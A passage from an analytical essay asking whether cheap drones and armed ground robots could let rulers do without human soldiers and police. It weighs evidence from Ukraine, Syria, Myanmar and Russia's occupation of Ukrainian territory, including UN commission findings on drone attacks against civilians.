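The 3rd Assault Brigade's capture of a Russian position in Kharkiv region, announced in July 2025, is better documented and went further, because the machines also took prisoners. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, Ukrainian infantry had already tried and failed to storm the position, a fortified line of trees. This time an FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines struck the entrance to a dugout. The blast did not destroy the dugout, so the operators sent a second robot. As it approached, two surviving Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. A pilot flew a small quadcopter down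 and signalled to them to follow it to the Ukrainian side, where they lay on the ground. Infantry then took the whole line of trees in 15 minutes without firing a shot.

The brigade's video shows the strike, the explosion and the sign. The rest depends mainly on the account of the operators, who had every reason to be proud of the operation. Even so, it is clear enough that machines beat the defenders before people occupied the ground.

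The surrender also shows a limit on using drones to make arrests. The two Russians followed the quadcopter because they had decided to give themselves up, and soldiers received them at the other end. If they had refused to come out, the operators could have killed them or left them there, but could not have dragged them out.

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that unmanned machines had taken a Russian position on their own "for the first time in the history of this war", although the 3rd Assault Brigade had claimed the same achievement nine months earlier. He said that Russian soldiers had surrendered and Ukraine had lost nobody, but did not give the position's location or size. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) quotes Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, who thought the position was probably small and secondary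 but its capture was a sign of a significant shift. Army Recognition's *Ukraine captures Russian position using only drones* estimates that it was 20 to 100 metres wide with 5 to 15 defenders, though this is an informed guess. It is unclear who held the position the next day, which matters more than who took it when judging whether machines could replace a regime's human enforcers.

Machines have now cleared buildings, which is supposed to be their hardest task. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes five Russian soldiers who slipped behind the Ukrainian front and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya. Three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed them all, with no Ukrainian soldiers nearby. So machines can clear a building if everyone inside is an enemy and it does not matter whether anyone survives, but a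 police force can seldom assume either.

There is less evidence about holding ground, but some has started to appear. The Atlantic Council's article arguing that drones cannot replace infantry opens with a robot that appears to have done so on a small scale. In late 2025, according to the unit that ran it, a single ground robot with a machine gun kept a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers in it, though it needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours. If the account is right, the robot held the ground in the sense that matters most at the front, by keeping the enemy off it.

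A 2026 Hoover Institution analysis describes such cases as part of a trend, with Ukraine increasingly using armed ground robots to take and hold ground as well as defend it. Cost is a large part of the reason. A typical robot costs about $24,000, and Ukraine's association of robot makers says a brigade could buy 77 of them for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. But the analysis also says that drones have been less useful for taking and holding ground than for hitting targets, and it expects robots to work alongside crewed armoured vehicles. It therefore supports the claim that robots can help troops take and hold ground, but not the broader claim that a ruler could do without human enforcers.

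CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* reports one robot maker's estimate that Ukraine would need 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year to replace most of the soldiers in its front-line positions. At $24,000 each, they would cost $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion a year. A firm that sells robots may well exaggerate the demand for them, and Ukraine's target for 2026 was only 50,000. But a state at war could find that much money, so price alone will not delay the replacement of infantry for long.

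The largest attempt so far shows that ground robots still have far to go. Of the 28 robots that attacked near Lyman in November 2026, 18 carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight were meant to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. These details come from Russian Telegram channels, which also say the attack failed. Axe expects the failure to matter little, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later attack may get through.

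The military argument is therefore weaker than its supporters tend to admit. Machines can take a small position from armed men, and a machine has probably held one for six weeks. But in the two captures where it is clear what happened next, people walked in afterwards, and people a few kilometres away steered the machines throughout. A ruler facing a few hundred rebels in the hills could use such a force today and would lose far fewer soldiers. But keeping enemies out of a trench does not help a ruler learn what is going on in a city.

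### What a ruler wants from people

Nearly all rulers want money, goods and soldiers, and to get them they need many people to keep doing skilled and often boring work for years. The threat of death is good at deterring acts that are easy to see from outside, such as crossing a field, but it is much worse at getting people to do this kind of work. Somebody has to judge whether people did the work well, and a drone's camera cannot show whether an accountant was careful. Killing a slow engineer also deprives the ruler of that engineer's work.

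Rulers depend on people mostly obeying when nobody is watching. People obey out of habit, for pay, because they fear a fine or a few nights in a cell, or because they think the ruler has a right to be obeyed. Drones can add to the fear, but they can inflict only the most extreme punishment, which is useless against minor offences such as filing a tax return late.

One participant in an online debate about drones and political power based the argument on legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. In this account, states don't conquer each other for profit because guerrillas can make the occupation ruinously expensive. The hard part is getting the conquered to accept the new government, and an occupier who fails at this can extract almost nothing from a modern economy. The same applies to civil wars, because knowing who your opponents are doesn't make it profitable to kill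 them. The participant argued that the only method that has worked is to fill the territory with riflemen and police, and that robots are no better than they are at persuading people to cooperate.

This puts too much weight on legitimacy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from industrial economies, including those of western Europe under Nazi Germany. French farms and factories supplied Germany on a huge scale between 1940 and 1944, although few French people thought the Germans had any right to rule them. But the Germans relied largely on French ministries, police and firms, which went on working under orders. An occupier can evidently manage without being accepted, at least for some years, as long as enough local people keep the administration running. The political argument therefore holds only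 in a weaker form, that a ruler needs people's cooperation, which they may give even to a government they hate.

Of the three things a ruler wants, drones could most plausibly deliver quiet. Orders to stay indoors after dark or not to gather in groups are simple, and a pilot can see from above whether people are obeying them. But this method fails when people protest by staying at home. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021, its opponents held "silent strikes" in which they closed their shops and emptied the streets. From the air, a successful silent strike looks the same as a successful curfew. Before the strike on the first anniversary of the coup, the army arrested shopkeepers who had announced that they would close. To get particular shops to open, it had to find out who owned them and send someone there.

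The main reply in the online debate was that rulers may stop wanting most of these things from their people. This extends Noah Smith's point about oil states to robots that guard the mines and run the factories that make more robots. The defender of legitimacy answered that no number of robots could secure a mine amid a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or drive out everyone who lived there. He added that a state interested only in a resource would usually do better to threaten the resource's owners and bargain with them, since they can wreck a mine before they lose it.

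The war in Ukraine supports the reply on the narrow question of guarding a mine. Drones are best at guarding fixed sites in thinly populated country. After the American invasion of 2003, Iraqi insurgents repeatedly cut the pipeline that carried oil from northern Iraq to Turkey, though thousands of guards were supposed to protect it. The guards could not be everywhere along hundreds of kilometres of pipe, but drones with thermal cameras could watch nearly all of it. Saboteurs could still attack the workers' housing, the power lines and the port, and some of them would be employees with passes.

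The defender of legitimacy thought robots could secure a resource only if their owner was prepared to kill or displace the inhabitants, a drastic step he expected few to take. This exception is more troubling than the mine itself, because drones are good at driving people out. Most inhabitants of the kill zone have left, and Russian drones have largely emptied the riverside districts of Kherson. A ruler who needed the land but not the people could clear it with a small force. This would not help the many rulers who live off their subjects.

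Another participant pointed out that some states at war want only to destroy an enemy's factories and missiles, which they can do without occupying anything. This is true of much recent warfare, but these states are not trying to rule the people they attack.

### Does indiscriminate force make people obey?

Both sides of this debate make assumptions about how people react when a government kills without knowing whom it is killing. A drone pilot can pick one man out of a group, but the violence is still indiscriminate if the pilot does not know what the man has done. Two of the best-known studies of earlier indiscriminate violence reached opposite conclusions.

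*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), by the political scientist Jason Lyall, examined Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Armies tend to shell places where rebels are already active, so a simple comparison makes shelling look as if it caused the attacks. But much of the Russian fire in Chechnya was meant to harass, and gunners fired at irregular intervals whether or not anyone had seen rebels, so the choice of villages was partly random. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the shelling. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. Shelling that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

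Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found the reverse in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They used the American military's regular ratings of who controlled each hamlet in South Vietnam, which ranged from firm government control to firm control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They compared hamlets that American and South Vietnamese aircraft bombed in 1969 with similar hamlets that the aircraft did not bomb. Some months later, the bombed hamlets had shifted towards the Viet Cong relative to the others. Because the Americans also tended to bomb where the insurgents were already strong, the researchers tested the result with several statistical methods, and it held up.

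A later study of the same war makes it harder to attribute this result to the choice of targets. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose security scores were just above and just below a rounding threshold. An American computer program had combined many answers about each hamlet into a score and then rounded it. The two groups were almost identical, but the hamlets just below the threshold received more bombs, and Viet Cong activity in them rose.

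The two findings may both be right, partly because Lyall counted attacks while Kocher and his colleagues measured control. A hamlet that insurgents run completely may see very few attacks because they have nobody left to fight there, so a fall in attacks does not always mean that the government is winning. This probably explains little of what happened in Chechnya, where the rebels were too few to govern many villages.

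The difference between the rebels probably matters more. The Viet Cong had their own officials, tax collectors and courts in much of the countryside, and North Vietnam supplied and reinforced them. A family that had lost its house to a bomb could turn to them for protection or revenge. Chechnya's rebels after 2000 were a scattered force of a few thousand at most, with little to offer a shelled village. Villagers who wanted the shelling to stop had good reason to ask the rebels to fight elsewhere. If so, indiscriminate force works best for a ruler when his opponents are already weak and people have nobody else to turn to.

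Both governments had large forces on the ground as well as fire from a distance. Russia had tens of thousands of soldiers in a republic of about a million people, and later a large force of Chechen police and militiamen, many of them former rebels. South Vietnam had more than a million American and South Vietnamese troops in 1969. The studies therefore measure what shelling and bombing added to a dense ground force, and we can learn little from them about what either would achieve without one. Lyall's result is the more encouraging for a ruler hoping to replace enforcers with machines, but it comes from a place that was full of enforcers. Both studies are also about armed resistance. Any government would welcome fewer ambushes, but it would still need a way to collect taxes.

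Drones could be more effective than either study suggests because, unlike artillery, they can spare people who obey. A shell falls on people who obeyed the curfew as well as on those who broke it, so obeying offers no safety and people have less reason to do it. A drone crew can strike only those who go out, which gives the threat a much better chance of working. People must believe that obeying will keep them safe, so crews have to hold their fire when people obey. The rule must also be one that a pilot can check from the air. A pilot can see whether people stay off the streets, but not whether they pay taxes or turn up for work.

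## The case that cheap drones strengthen a ruler's opponents

In Ukraine both armies have drones, and volunteers build some of them in garages and spare rooms. Both arguments so far, however, assume that only the ruler has them. A third group of writers concludes that cheap drones will mostly help rebels, gangs and mutineers, and that a ruler will therefore face more armed rivals and need more protection.

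Matthew Petti wrote in October 2026 in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, that the first military drones strengthened "top-down power" because they were expensive aircraft, useful only to governments that could afford mass surveillance. He calls the new, cheap ones a poor man's air force. Israel pioneered drone surveillance while it occupied southern Lebanon, and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah has since surprised Israel's army with cheap drones steered through optical cable. In Yemen, where the CIA carried out its first known drone killing outside a battlefield in 2002, militias on both sides of the civil war now fly cheap attack drones.

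### How ordinary parts could arm a ruler's rivals

FPV drones use the same kinds of motors, batteries, cameras and radios that hobbyists buy for racing. The larger drones that farmers and film crews buy can carry a bomb instead of fertiliser or a camera. Reason's *Ukraine's Drones Just Took Down a Chunk of Russia's Bomber Fleet* (2025) argues that governments are unlikely to ban consumer drones, because industry and rescue services rely on them, and that the parts and know-how would remain easy to get even under a ban.

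Private citizens can also organise every step from designing a drone to striking with it. In a January 2026 study for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Mariya Omelicheva describes a Russian strike near Chasiv Yar in April 2025. Volunteers in Tula had made the drone with money from donors on the messaging app Telegram. A start-up founded the year before had designed the targeting system. A civilian with little flying experience piloted the drone for Española, a unit of football hooligans whose leader says fans pay for everything it has. On the Ukrainian side, a volunteer network called DrukArmy ("Print Army") makes drone parts on thousands of home 3D printers.

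Omelicheva expects such networks to survive a ceasefire, as militias did in Libya after Gaddafi's fall. Española appeals to men who care more about glory than loyalty to the Kremlin, and the military bloggers who raise money for drones have helped force out several Russian generals. The people in her examples fight for their government, but a ruler who relies on them has more armed and well-connected people to satisfy. Heather Roff predicted the opposite, a smaller winning coalition.

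Patrikarakos (2025), a foreign correspondent, thinks gunpowder reduced the political weight of ordinary men, because it made war bigger and more expensive, so states had to tax more and centralise. Noah Smith had credited guns with the opposite effect. Patrikarakos expects drones to undo this centralisation, because an F-16 fighter costs about $30 million and takes years to learn to fly, while a drone costs a few thousand dollars at most and a pilot can learn in days. His main example is Operation Spider Web of June 2025, in which Ukraine smuggled more than 100 FPV drones into Russia on lorries and attacked four air bases. He suggests that even Vladimir Putin is no longer safe far behind the front.

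Spider Web is weak evidence that cheap drones strengthen a ruler's opponents, because a state's intelligence service spent 18 months preparing it. Patrikarakos's own account of gunpowder also supports the opposite conclusion. If the cost of fighting a whole war centralises power, the price of one drone matters less than the number a war consumes. One Russian Telegram channel raised about $374,000 for quadcopters in August and September 2024, according to Omelicheva. That would buy roughly 1,000 of the cheapest FPV drones. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in a year, according to ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates*, which is about 1,000 every four hours.

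But a rebel group can cause a ruler trouble without winning a war of that size. The ruler has to protect barracks, airfields, ministries and convoys, and an attacker needs to find only one that is badly defended. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 is a warning to anyone hoping to replace guards with machines. Israel had fitted its fence around Gaza with cameras and remote-controlled machine guns, and Hamas used consumer drones to knock out the guns and the communications towers before thousands of gunmen crossed.

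### How far drones have spread

ACLED, an organisation that counts violent events around the world, found in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels, and 58 of them first attacked with drones in 2025.

In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's count rose from none in 2023 to 333 in 2025. ADF Magazine reports that analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before.

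These figures show how many groups have drones, but not whether rulers are losing. ACLED also found that government forces took part in 74 per cent of violent events in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier. The war in Ukraine accounts for much of that share, so the figure doesn't show that drones have favoured governments either. Syria and Myanmar are better tests, because in both countries rebels with drones took large areas from a dictatorship.

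### Syria, where the army also stopped fighting

On 27 November 2024 a coalition led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that governed Idlib in north-western Syria, began an offensive towards Aleppo. Aleppo fell two days later, and on 8 December the rebels entered Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

HTS had been making drones since 2019. *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald, 2024) describes small workshops in safe houses, 3D printers for parts that were hard to buy, and pilots who trained on flight simulators. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly provided about 20 specialists and 150 FPV drones. In the first hours of the offensive, swarms of explosive drones hit army posts, tank hideouts and lookouts, according to Syria Weekly's *SPECIAL* (2024). Other drones searched for army positions in Aleppo and Hama and tracked the army's senior officers.

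*Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force* (Dass 2024) makes the strongest case that drones mattered. The group's drone unit carried out up to 20 strikes a day during the offensive. Drones killed three brigadier generals, and others dropped leaflets encouraging people to defect. Arab Center Washington DC's *Deciphering the Quick Collapse of the Assad Regime* lists the rebels' better weapons, including drones, as the first of four causes of the regime's collapse. McDonald considers drones important but secondary to the rebels' five years of professional training and the weakness of the regime and its allies.

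The numbers support McDonald. Twenty strikes a day for twelve days is 240 strikes. Even if each had killed or wounded ten soldiers, the total would be 2,400, less than 2 per cent of the 130,000 that Assad's army had on paper in 2020. Drones had also failed to move the front in October 2023, when a drone attack on the military academy in Homs, widely attributed to HTS, killed more than 100 people.

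Reuters interviewed deserters, officers and allied commanders to find out what had happened to that army. Its account, reprinted as Citizen Digital's *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, does not mention drones. Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript earning $40 a month, was at a post near Idlib that should have had nine soldiers but had three, because others had bribed officers to let them off. His commander phoned to say a rebel convoy was coming and told him to stand and fight. Khouli put his phone on airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes and walked away. When he looked back, others were following him.

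Iranian advisers and Hezbollah, who had run much of the army's command, had mostly left by then. Soldiers elsewhere abandoned their posts even when they faced only unarmed protesters. New Lines' *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army* reports that many officers installed a fake charity app in the summer of 2024 that gave someone access to their phones. It argues that drones contributed but were "hardly enough" to explain the collapse.

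The effects of drones and morale cannot be fully separated, because killing generals and hitting posts without warning also frightens the soldiers who survive. Most likely, drones helped the rebels break through near Aleppo, and the army's refusal to fight let them advance to Damascus. Without drones, Assad would probably still have fallen, but more slowly and after more fighting.

Assad's last days also suggest that a regime cannot rule from the air alone. Russian jets bombed the rebels as they advanced on Hama and Homs, but Assad had no effective troops left on the ground to take advantage of the strikes. Even if drones had replaced the soldiers who deserted, they would still have depended on his officers, who were stealing fuel and generators to sell.

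### Myanmar, where the junta caught up

Myanmar's war has lasted much longer, so it shows what happens after a ruler has had time to respond. After the 2021 coup, protesters who fled to the borderlands joined ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which draws on 17 interviews, dates the resistance's first drone attack to December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by the resistance. Fighters first adapted quadcopters and crop-spraying drones to drop bombs, and later built their own drones from commercial parts.

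The high point was Operation 1027, an offensive by three ethnic armies and their allies in northern Shan State in late 2023. The attackers are thought to have dropped some 20,000 bombs from drones, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), and took more territory from the army at one time than anyone had before. In Kayah State, fighters captured the town of Shadaw without a firefight. In April 2024, drones attacked military sites in the capital and, four days later, a regional command during a visit by the junta's second-in-command, who survived.

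Morale mattered here too. The army was short of men, and its soldiers often deserted when they met resistance. Some groups that had run out of bombs flew unarmed drones over bunkers and checkpoints to wear down the soldiers inside, which only works if they are already thinking of leaving.

In response, the junta's leader visited Chinese drone makers in November 2023 and reportedly ordered thousands of parts, and the army formed a drone unit and copied some of the rebels' designs. It put jammers in nearly all its major bases. The jammers blocked four radio channels, and most rebel drones could use only three. In September 2024 the junta asked China to stop exports of drone parts to the resistance, and it reportedly ordered the arrest of people who imported or sold them. A crop-spraying drone that cost rebels $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025.

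In January 2024 the resistance carried out more than 130 drone strike events and the army five or six. By February 2025 the army was ahead, with nearly 50 against fewer than 40. The resistance total had started to fall early in 2024, months before the request to China, so export controls cannot explain all of the decline. A ceasefire in northern Shan State that January probably explains some of it. ACLED counts drones used during a battle as part of the battle, so these figures leave out much of the fighting in which drones mattered most.

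The army then won back ground, but drones were only part of the reason. *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, attributes the recovery to conscription as well as a larger drone fleet. Troops who used to flee when losses mounted now kept coming, and one rebel fighter said, "After one soldier died, another one came up to take his place." According to Stratsea, China also pressed an ethnic army to hand back Lashio, the main town in northern Shan State.

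The junta had strong reasons to replace soldiers with machines, but it drafted more soldiers and put some of them in the air. Sterman (2026), in *Is Unmanned No Longer a Key Capability of Drone Warfare?*, cites the rebel government's count of air attacks since 2025, which includes more than 7,500 by ordinary aircraft, more than 1,600 by light crewed craft such as motorised paragliders and 1,459 by drones. Drones made up about one in seven of these attacks.

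Horsey, Ellis and colleagues judge in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025) that Myanmar's junta has reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it. Resistance officials told Karen News that the junta turned to FPV drones near Myawaddy, on the Thai border, in November 2026, after it had lost many infantry and Thailand had complained about stray shells (*Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026).

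Myanmar's rebels are targeting the helicopters that supply the army's isolated garrisons. Resistance attacks have reportedly damaged or destroyed six helicopters of the main type since 2021, though not all with drones, and the evidence for individual claims is thin. The tactic still makes sense, because a helicopter has to hover or land at a predictable place and a drone costing a few hundred dollars only has to reach its rotor, as The Midgard OSINT Review (2026) points out in *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*.

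### What a state can do about rebel drones

Myanmar's junta, which is neither rich nor competent by the standards of most governments, used three advantages that states usually have.

The first is jamming. A small group in Sagaing went back to fighting on the ground after it lost seven drones to jammers. But jamming also hurts the side that uses it. During the siege of Falam, the army left its jammers running, and the rebels took its last base there with rifles. Rebels jam drones too. In September 2026 the Arakan Army, an ethnic army in the west, was bringing down junta drones that carried food and ammunition to a besieged base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. Cable-steered drones like those in Ukraine would get past the junta's jammers.

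A government can also control the networks that drones use. Ukraine controlled its Spider Web drones through Russia's own mobile network, as Meduza's *How drones change everything, and nothing* explains. Russian authorities have since often switched off mobile internet across whole regions to hinder Ukrainian drones. These shutdowns also stop card payments and taxi apps. A ruler can impose one for a day or two without much trouble, but a permanent shutdown is expensive.

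The junta's third advantage is supply. ACLED's Su Mon Thant told DW that while resistance groups struggle to get two drones in three months, the junta can order a thousand from China at once. Rebels can still get around import controls by buying parts instead of whole drones and sending people to search the electronics markets of southern China. The junta uses the same long supply chains, and obtained European anti-jamming parts through a Chinese company, according to *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* (Kannan, 2026).

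China has a near-monopoly on cheap drone parts, so it partly controls who gets this advantage. Russia and Ukraine both build their drones with Chinese components, though China officially bans such sales to either. Meduza found no open attempt by China to use this control to decide the war, but China could favour one side, as it did in Myanmar. If China wanted a ruler to fall, the parts could go to the ruler's opponents instead.

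### Who gains, and when

Opponents gain most from drones when they hold land that the police cannot enter. HTS held Idlib, on the Turkish border, and Myanmar's resistance held the borderlands. In such places, opponents can run workshops, test explosives and train pilots for years. Protesters in a capital full of informers and cameras can do none of this for long. Cheap drones therefore threaten a ruler much more in a civil war or an occupation than during ordinary repression at home.

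Opponents also benefit when the ruler's troops are stationed in isolated posts that need supplies and don't want to be there. Adopting drones first gives opponents a further, temporary advantage. Myanmar's rebels had about two years before the junta took drones seriously, while Russia and Ukraine copy each other's innovations quickly.

A ruler does better with money, a friendly supplier, control of the phone network and time to learn. The ruler also needs soldiers who will stay and fight, which Assad lacked. In both countries drones worked best against enforcers who were already unwilling, so a ruler who neglects the enforcers while hoping to replace them would be most vulnerable during the changeover.

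Opponents who have no territory or army can still attack a ruler with drones. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was giving a speech. He was unhurt, but soldiers ran for cover in front of television cameras. Jammers and interceptor drones can protect a leader at a parade, but finding the next group of plotters before they launch takes informers and detectives.

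## Occupation: what Russia does with drones and what it does with people

Russia has more drones than almost any other state, and it rules several million Ukrainians, most of whom did not choose its rule. If drones could control a population, Russia would have a strong reason to use them that way there. The evidence so far suggests that it uses drones mainly against Ukrainians outside the territory it occupies.

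Most of that evidence comes from the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in March 2022. Its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) covers the right bank of the river Dnipro, which Ukraine governs and Russian drones can reach, and the part of Zaporizhzhia region that Russia occupies. The commission found that Russian authorities drove civilians out of their homes in both areas, using drones on the right bank and security officers, judges and clerks in occupied Zaporizhzhia.

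### Drones over the right bank of the Dnipro

Russian troops held Kherson, on the right bank of the Dnipro, from March to November 2022, then withdrew across the river, which has been the front line there ever since. In July 2024, drone crews on the Russian side began hunting civilians on the right bank. By May 2025 they had killed nearly 150 people along more than 100 km, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN commission says Russian drone attacks against Kherson amount to crimes*. By October the UN commission had found the same pattern along more than 300 km, in Kherson, Mykolaiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, where local authorities counted over 200 dead and over 2,000 injured.

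The crews kept drones over villages for long periods, looking for signs of life, and struck houses where something moved in the yard. One woman stopped hanging out her washing because it would show that somebody lived there. In many attacks, one drone broke a hole in a roof, another dropped an explosive through it to start a fire, and others circled to keep the neighbours from putting the fire out.

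Crews also attacked services that made places habitable, including substations, water installations, generators and phone masts, and they attacked a crowd collecting food aid. One ambulance went back into service after repairs in July 2025, and another drone hit it 12 days later. A man in Dnipropetrovsk region told the commission that drones came within 15 to 20 minutes if their operators saw anyone repairing the power supply.

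Telegram channels close to the drone units made clear that the attacks were meant to drive residents out. They published a map of Kherson as a "red zone", warned emergency crews that they would become priority targets and told residents to leave. Thousands left, and some places are almost empty. Those who stayed were mostly old, disabled, too poor to move or looking after someone. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. It considered the operators' intent beyond doubt because they had watched their victims on live video.

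Drones can enforce an order to leave, because a pilot can see who has stayed and people who obey get out of range. Even so, the results have been slow and incomplete. Drones caused only part of the fall in population, since many people had already left during the occupation of 2022 and the shelling that followed. Some people still won't go. After two years of attacks, people in Kherson were still buying and selling within range of the drones. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) shows footage from August 2026 of Russian drones attacking people at a market there, including a man selling vegetables.

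Russia's drones have gained it nothing else from the people of the right bank. Residents there do not pay Russian taxes, carry Russian passports or serve in the Russian army. Most shops, pharmacies and clinics in the affected places have closed, so Russia would find little to tax if it took them now.

Russia has put similar pressure on much larger cities. The commission's October 2026 findings, summarised in United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), describe attacks on power and heating by hundreds of drones and missiles at a time. Millions of people endured long cuts in heating, water and electricity during a winter when temperatures fell to minus 21°C. The commission concluded that Russia did this deliberately to make civilians suffer. The attacks have not brought any of these cities under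 Russian rule, and Kyiv had no Russian officials to whom residents could have submitted.

### Security officers and paperwork in occupied Zaporizhzhia

In July 2022 Yevhen Balytskyi, whom Russia had appointed to run the occupied part of Zaporizhzhia region, decreed that his administration would expel people for "extremist activities". These included discrediting the Russian authorities and obstructing officials preparing a referendum on joining Russia. Russia claims to have annexed the whole region that September, though it holds only part of it.

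Officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, and of other bodies then had to find the offenders. They arrested people they accused of supporting Ukraine or refusing to cooperate, interrogated them, searched their homes and took their papers, phones, money and house keys. They used or threatened violence against many detainees to make them sign prepared statements or incriminate themselves on camera.

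In 2022 and 2023 the officers drove these prisoners, blindfolded, to a checkpoint at Vasylivka, at the edge of Russian-held territory. There an army officer read out an expulsion order. One order gave "lying on the Internet" as a reason. The prisoners had to walk 10 to 15 km through mined ground, with shelling nearby, to reach the Ukrainian side. Some went missing. Russian journalists filmed the expulsions, and one victim said the officers had repeated the scene for the cameras. The intended audience was probably the neighbours who had stayed behind. In several cases the officers only staged the expulsion, then took the prisoners to a nearby village for forced labour.

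The method became more bureaucratic in 2024, when Russia began deporting people to Georgia. Sometimes the authorities faked a curfew violation by taking a detainee to a public place after dark, where police charged the detainee with being there. A judge then ordered a period of detention in a standard-form decision, and the authorities repeated the process. A migration office that Russia's interior ministry had opened in 2023 ordered the deportations, citing FSB decisions that barred people from returning for 20 to 40 years on average. Escorts took groups of deportees to the border and ordered them to cross. By 2025, more than 540 people who said Russia had deported them had asked the Ukrainian embassy in Georgia for help.

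A drone could have killed these people for being outdoors at night, but the FSB wanted to remove them through an official process, with a file, a signature and a conviction, which took a lot of work. Expelling one person could involve arresting officers, an interrogator, guards, a police officer to write up the charge, a judge, a migration clerk, a senior official to approve the order and an escort to the border.

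Russia also wanted the inhabitants to become Russian citizens. FSB officers left people without Ukrainian papers, which pushed them to apply for Russian ones, and then often blocked the applications of those they meant to deport. In March 2025 President Vladimir Putin decreed that Ukrainians without a legal right to stay must obtain one or leave by 10 September. A Russian passport puts its holder on the state's registers, which makes people easier to tax and young men easier to conscript. Drones cannot issue passports, so Russia needs officials on the ground to do it.

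The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (March 2026) covers 72 trials in which Russia prosecuted 68 civilians and 60 prisoners of war, in four courts in Russia and eight in occupied areas. Three trials were still going on, and the other 69 had all ended in convictions, with sentences from eight years to life. Investigators had tortured people into confessing and forced relatives to testify. One woman was convicted of murdering a man she said she had never met, and the main witness later told her that she had testified on the FSB's instructions.

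Trying the accused cost Russia much more than shooting them would have. It presumably thought the trials were worth the expense because they produced footage for its media, made the repression look lawful and left it with prisoners, a few of whom it later exchanged.

Russia relied heavily on troops when it first occupied a place. The same report describes large numbers of soldiers systematically searching homes, setting curfews and running checkpoints. Some of them raped women and girls, and when one victim complained to their superiors, she was met with denial, threats and a cover-up. Putting soldiers in people's homes therefore did terrible harm to the inhabitants that drones would not have done in the same way. The occupation authorities also moved children away, in 1,205 cases that the commission verified, and 80 per cent of those children have not returned.

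This record doesn't prove that Russia couldn't have used drones instead. Its security services worked like this long before drones were cheap, and in 2022 they had plenty of soldiers to call on. But Russia has since had good reason to use fewer people. In October 2026 the commission found that Russia had trafficked men from 29 countries into its army. Of 85 deserters it had interviewed by March, 61 described commanders using violence or detention against their own soldiers, often for refusing to join assaults. An army that needs men this badly would gain a great deal from policing occupied territory with drones, but in the commission's account people still did the policing.

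### How far the commission's evidence reaches

The commission's evidence is strongest for the right bank, because its investigators could go to Ukraine and talk to survivors, doctors and firefighters. For the October 2025 report they interviewed 226 people and examined more than 500 videos, and they established where 247 of the videos were filmed. Many of the videos came from channels linked to the drone units. The totals of dead and injured come from Ukrainian local authorities, who are a party to the war, but the UN human rights office separately found that short-range drones had become the leading cause of civilian casualties near the front.

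Russia does not recognise the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine and by March 2026 had left 39 of its requests unanswered, so the commission had to investigate the occupied areas from a distance. It relied on people who had got out, copies of deportation orders and the occupiers' own statements. Balytskyi, for example, told Russian media in 2024 that his administration had evicted "a large number of families".

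Russia mostly expelled or imprisoned people who refused to cooperate or whom the FSB suspected of refusing. Those who took the passport, kept their jobs and said nothing hardly appear in this evidence, although their obedience is what an occupier most wants. The reports are therefore better evidence of how Russia treats resisters than of why everybody else complies. Obvious reasons for complying include fear of the FSB, the need for a pension or wages, and not wanting to lose a house.

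Russia accuses Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones on the occupied left bank of the Dnipro. The commission wrote to the Russian government, checked online material and interviewed former residents, none of whom had seen such an attack on a civilian target. It reached no conclusion because it could not enter the area, worried about the safety of witnesses and got no answers from Russia. It had the same problem in 2026 when it examined Ukrainian strikes on energy supplies in Russia and the occupied areas. These allegations remain unresolved, and the difference between the findings on the two sides partly reflects where the investigators could go.

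### How many enforcers an occupation needs

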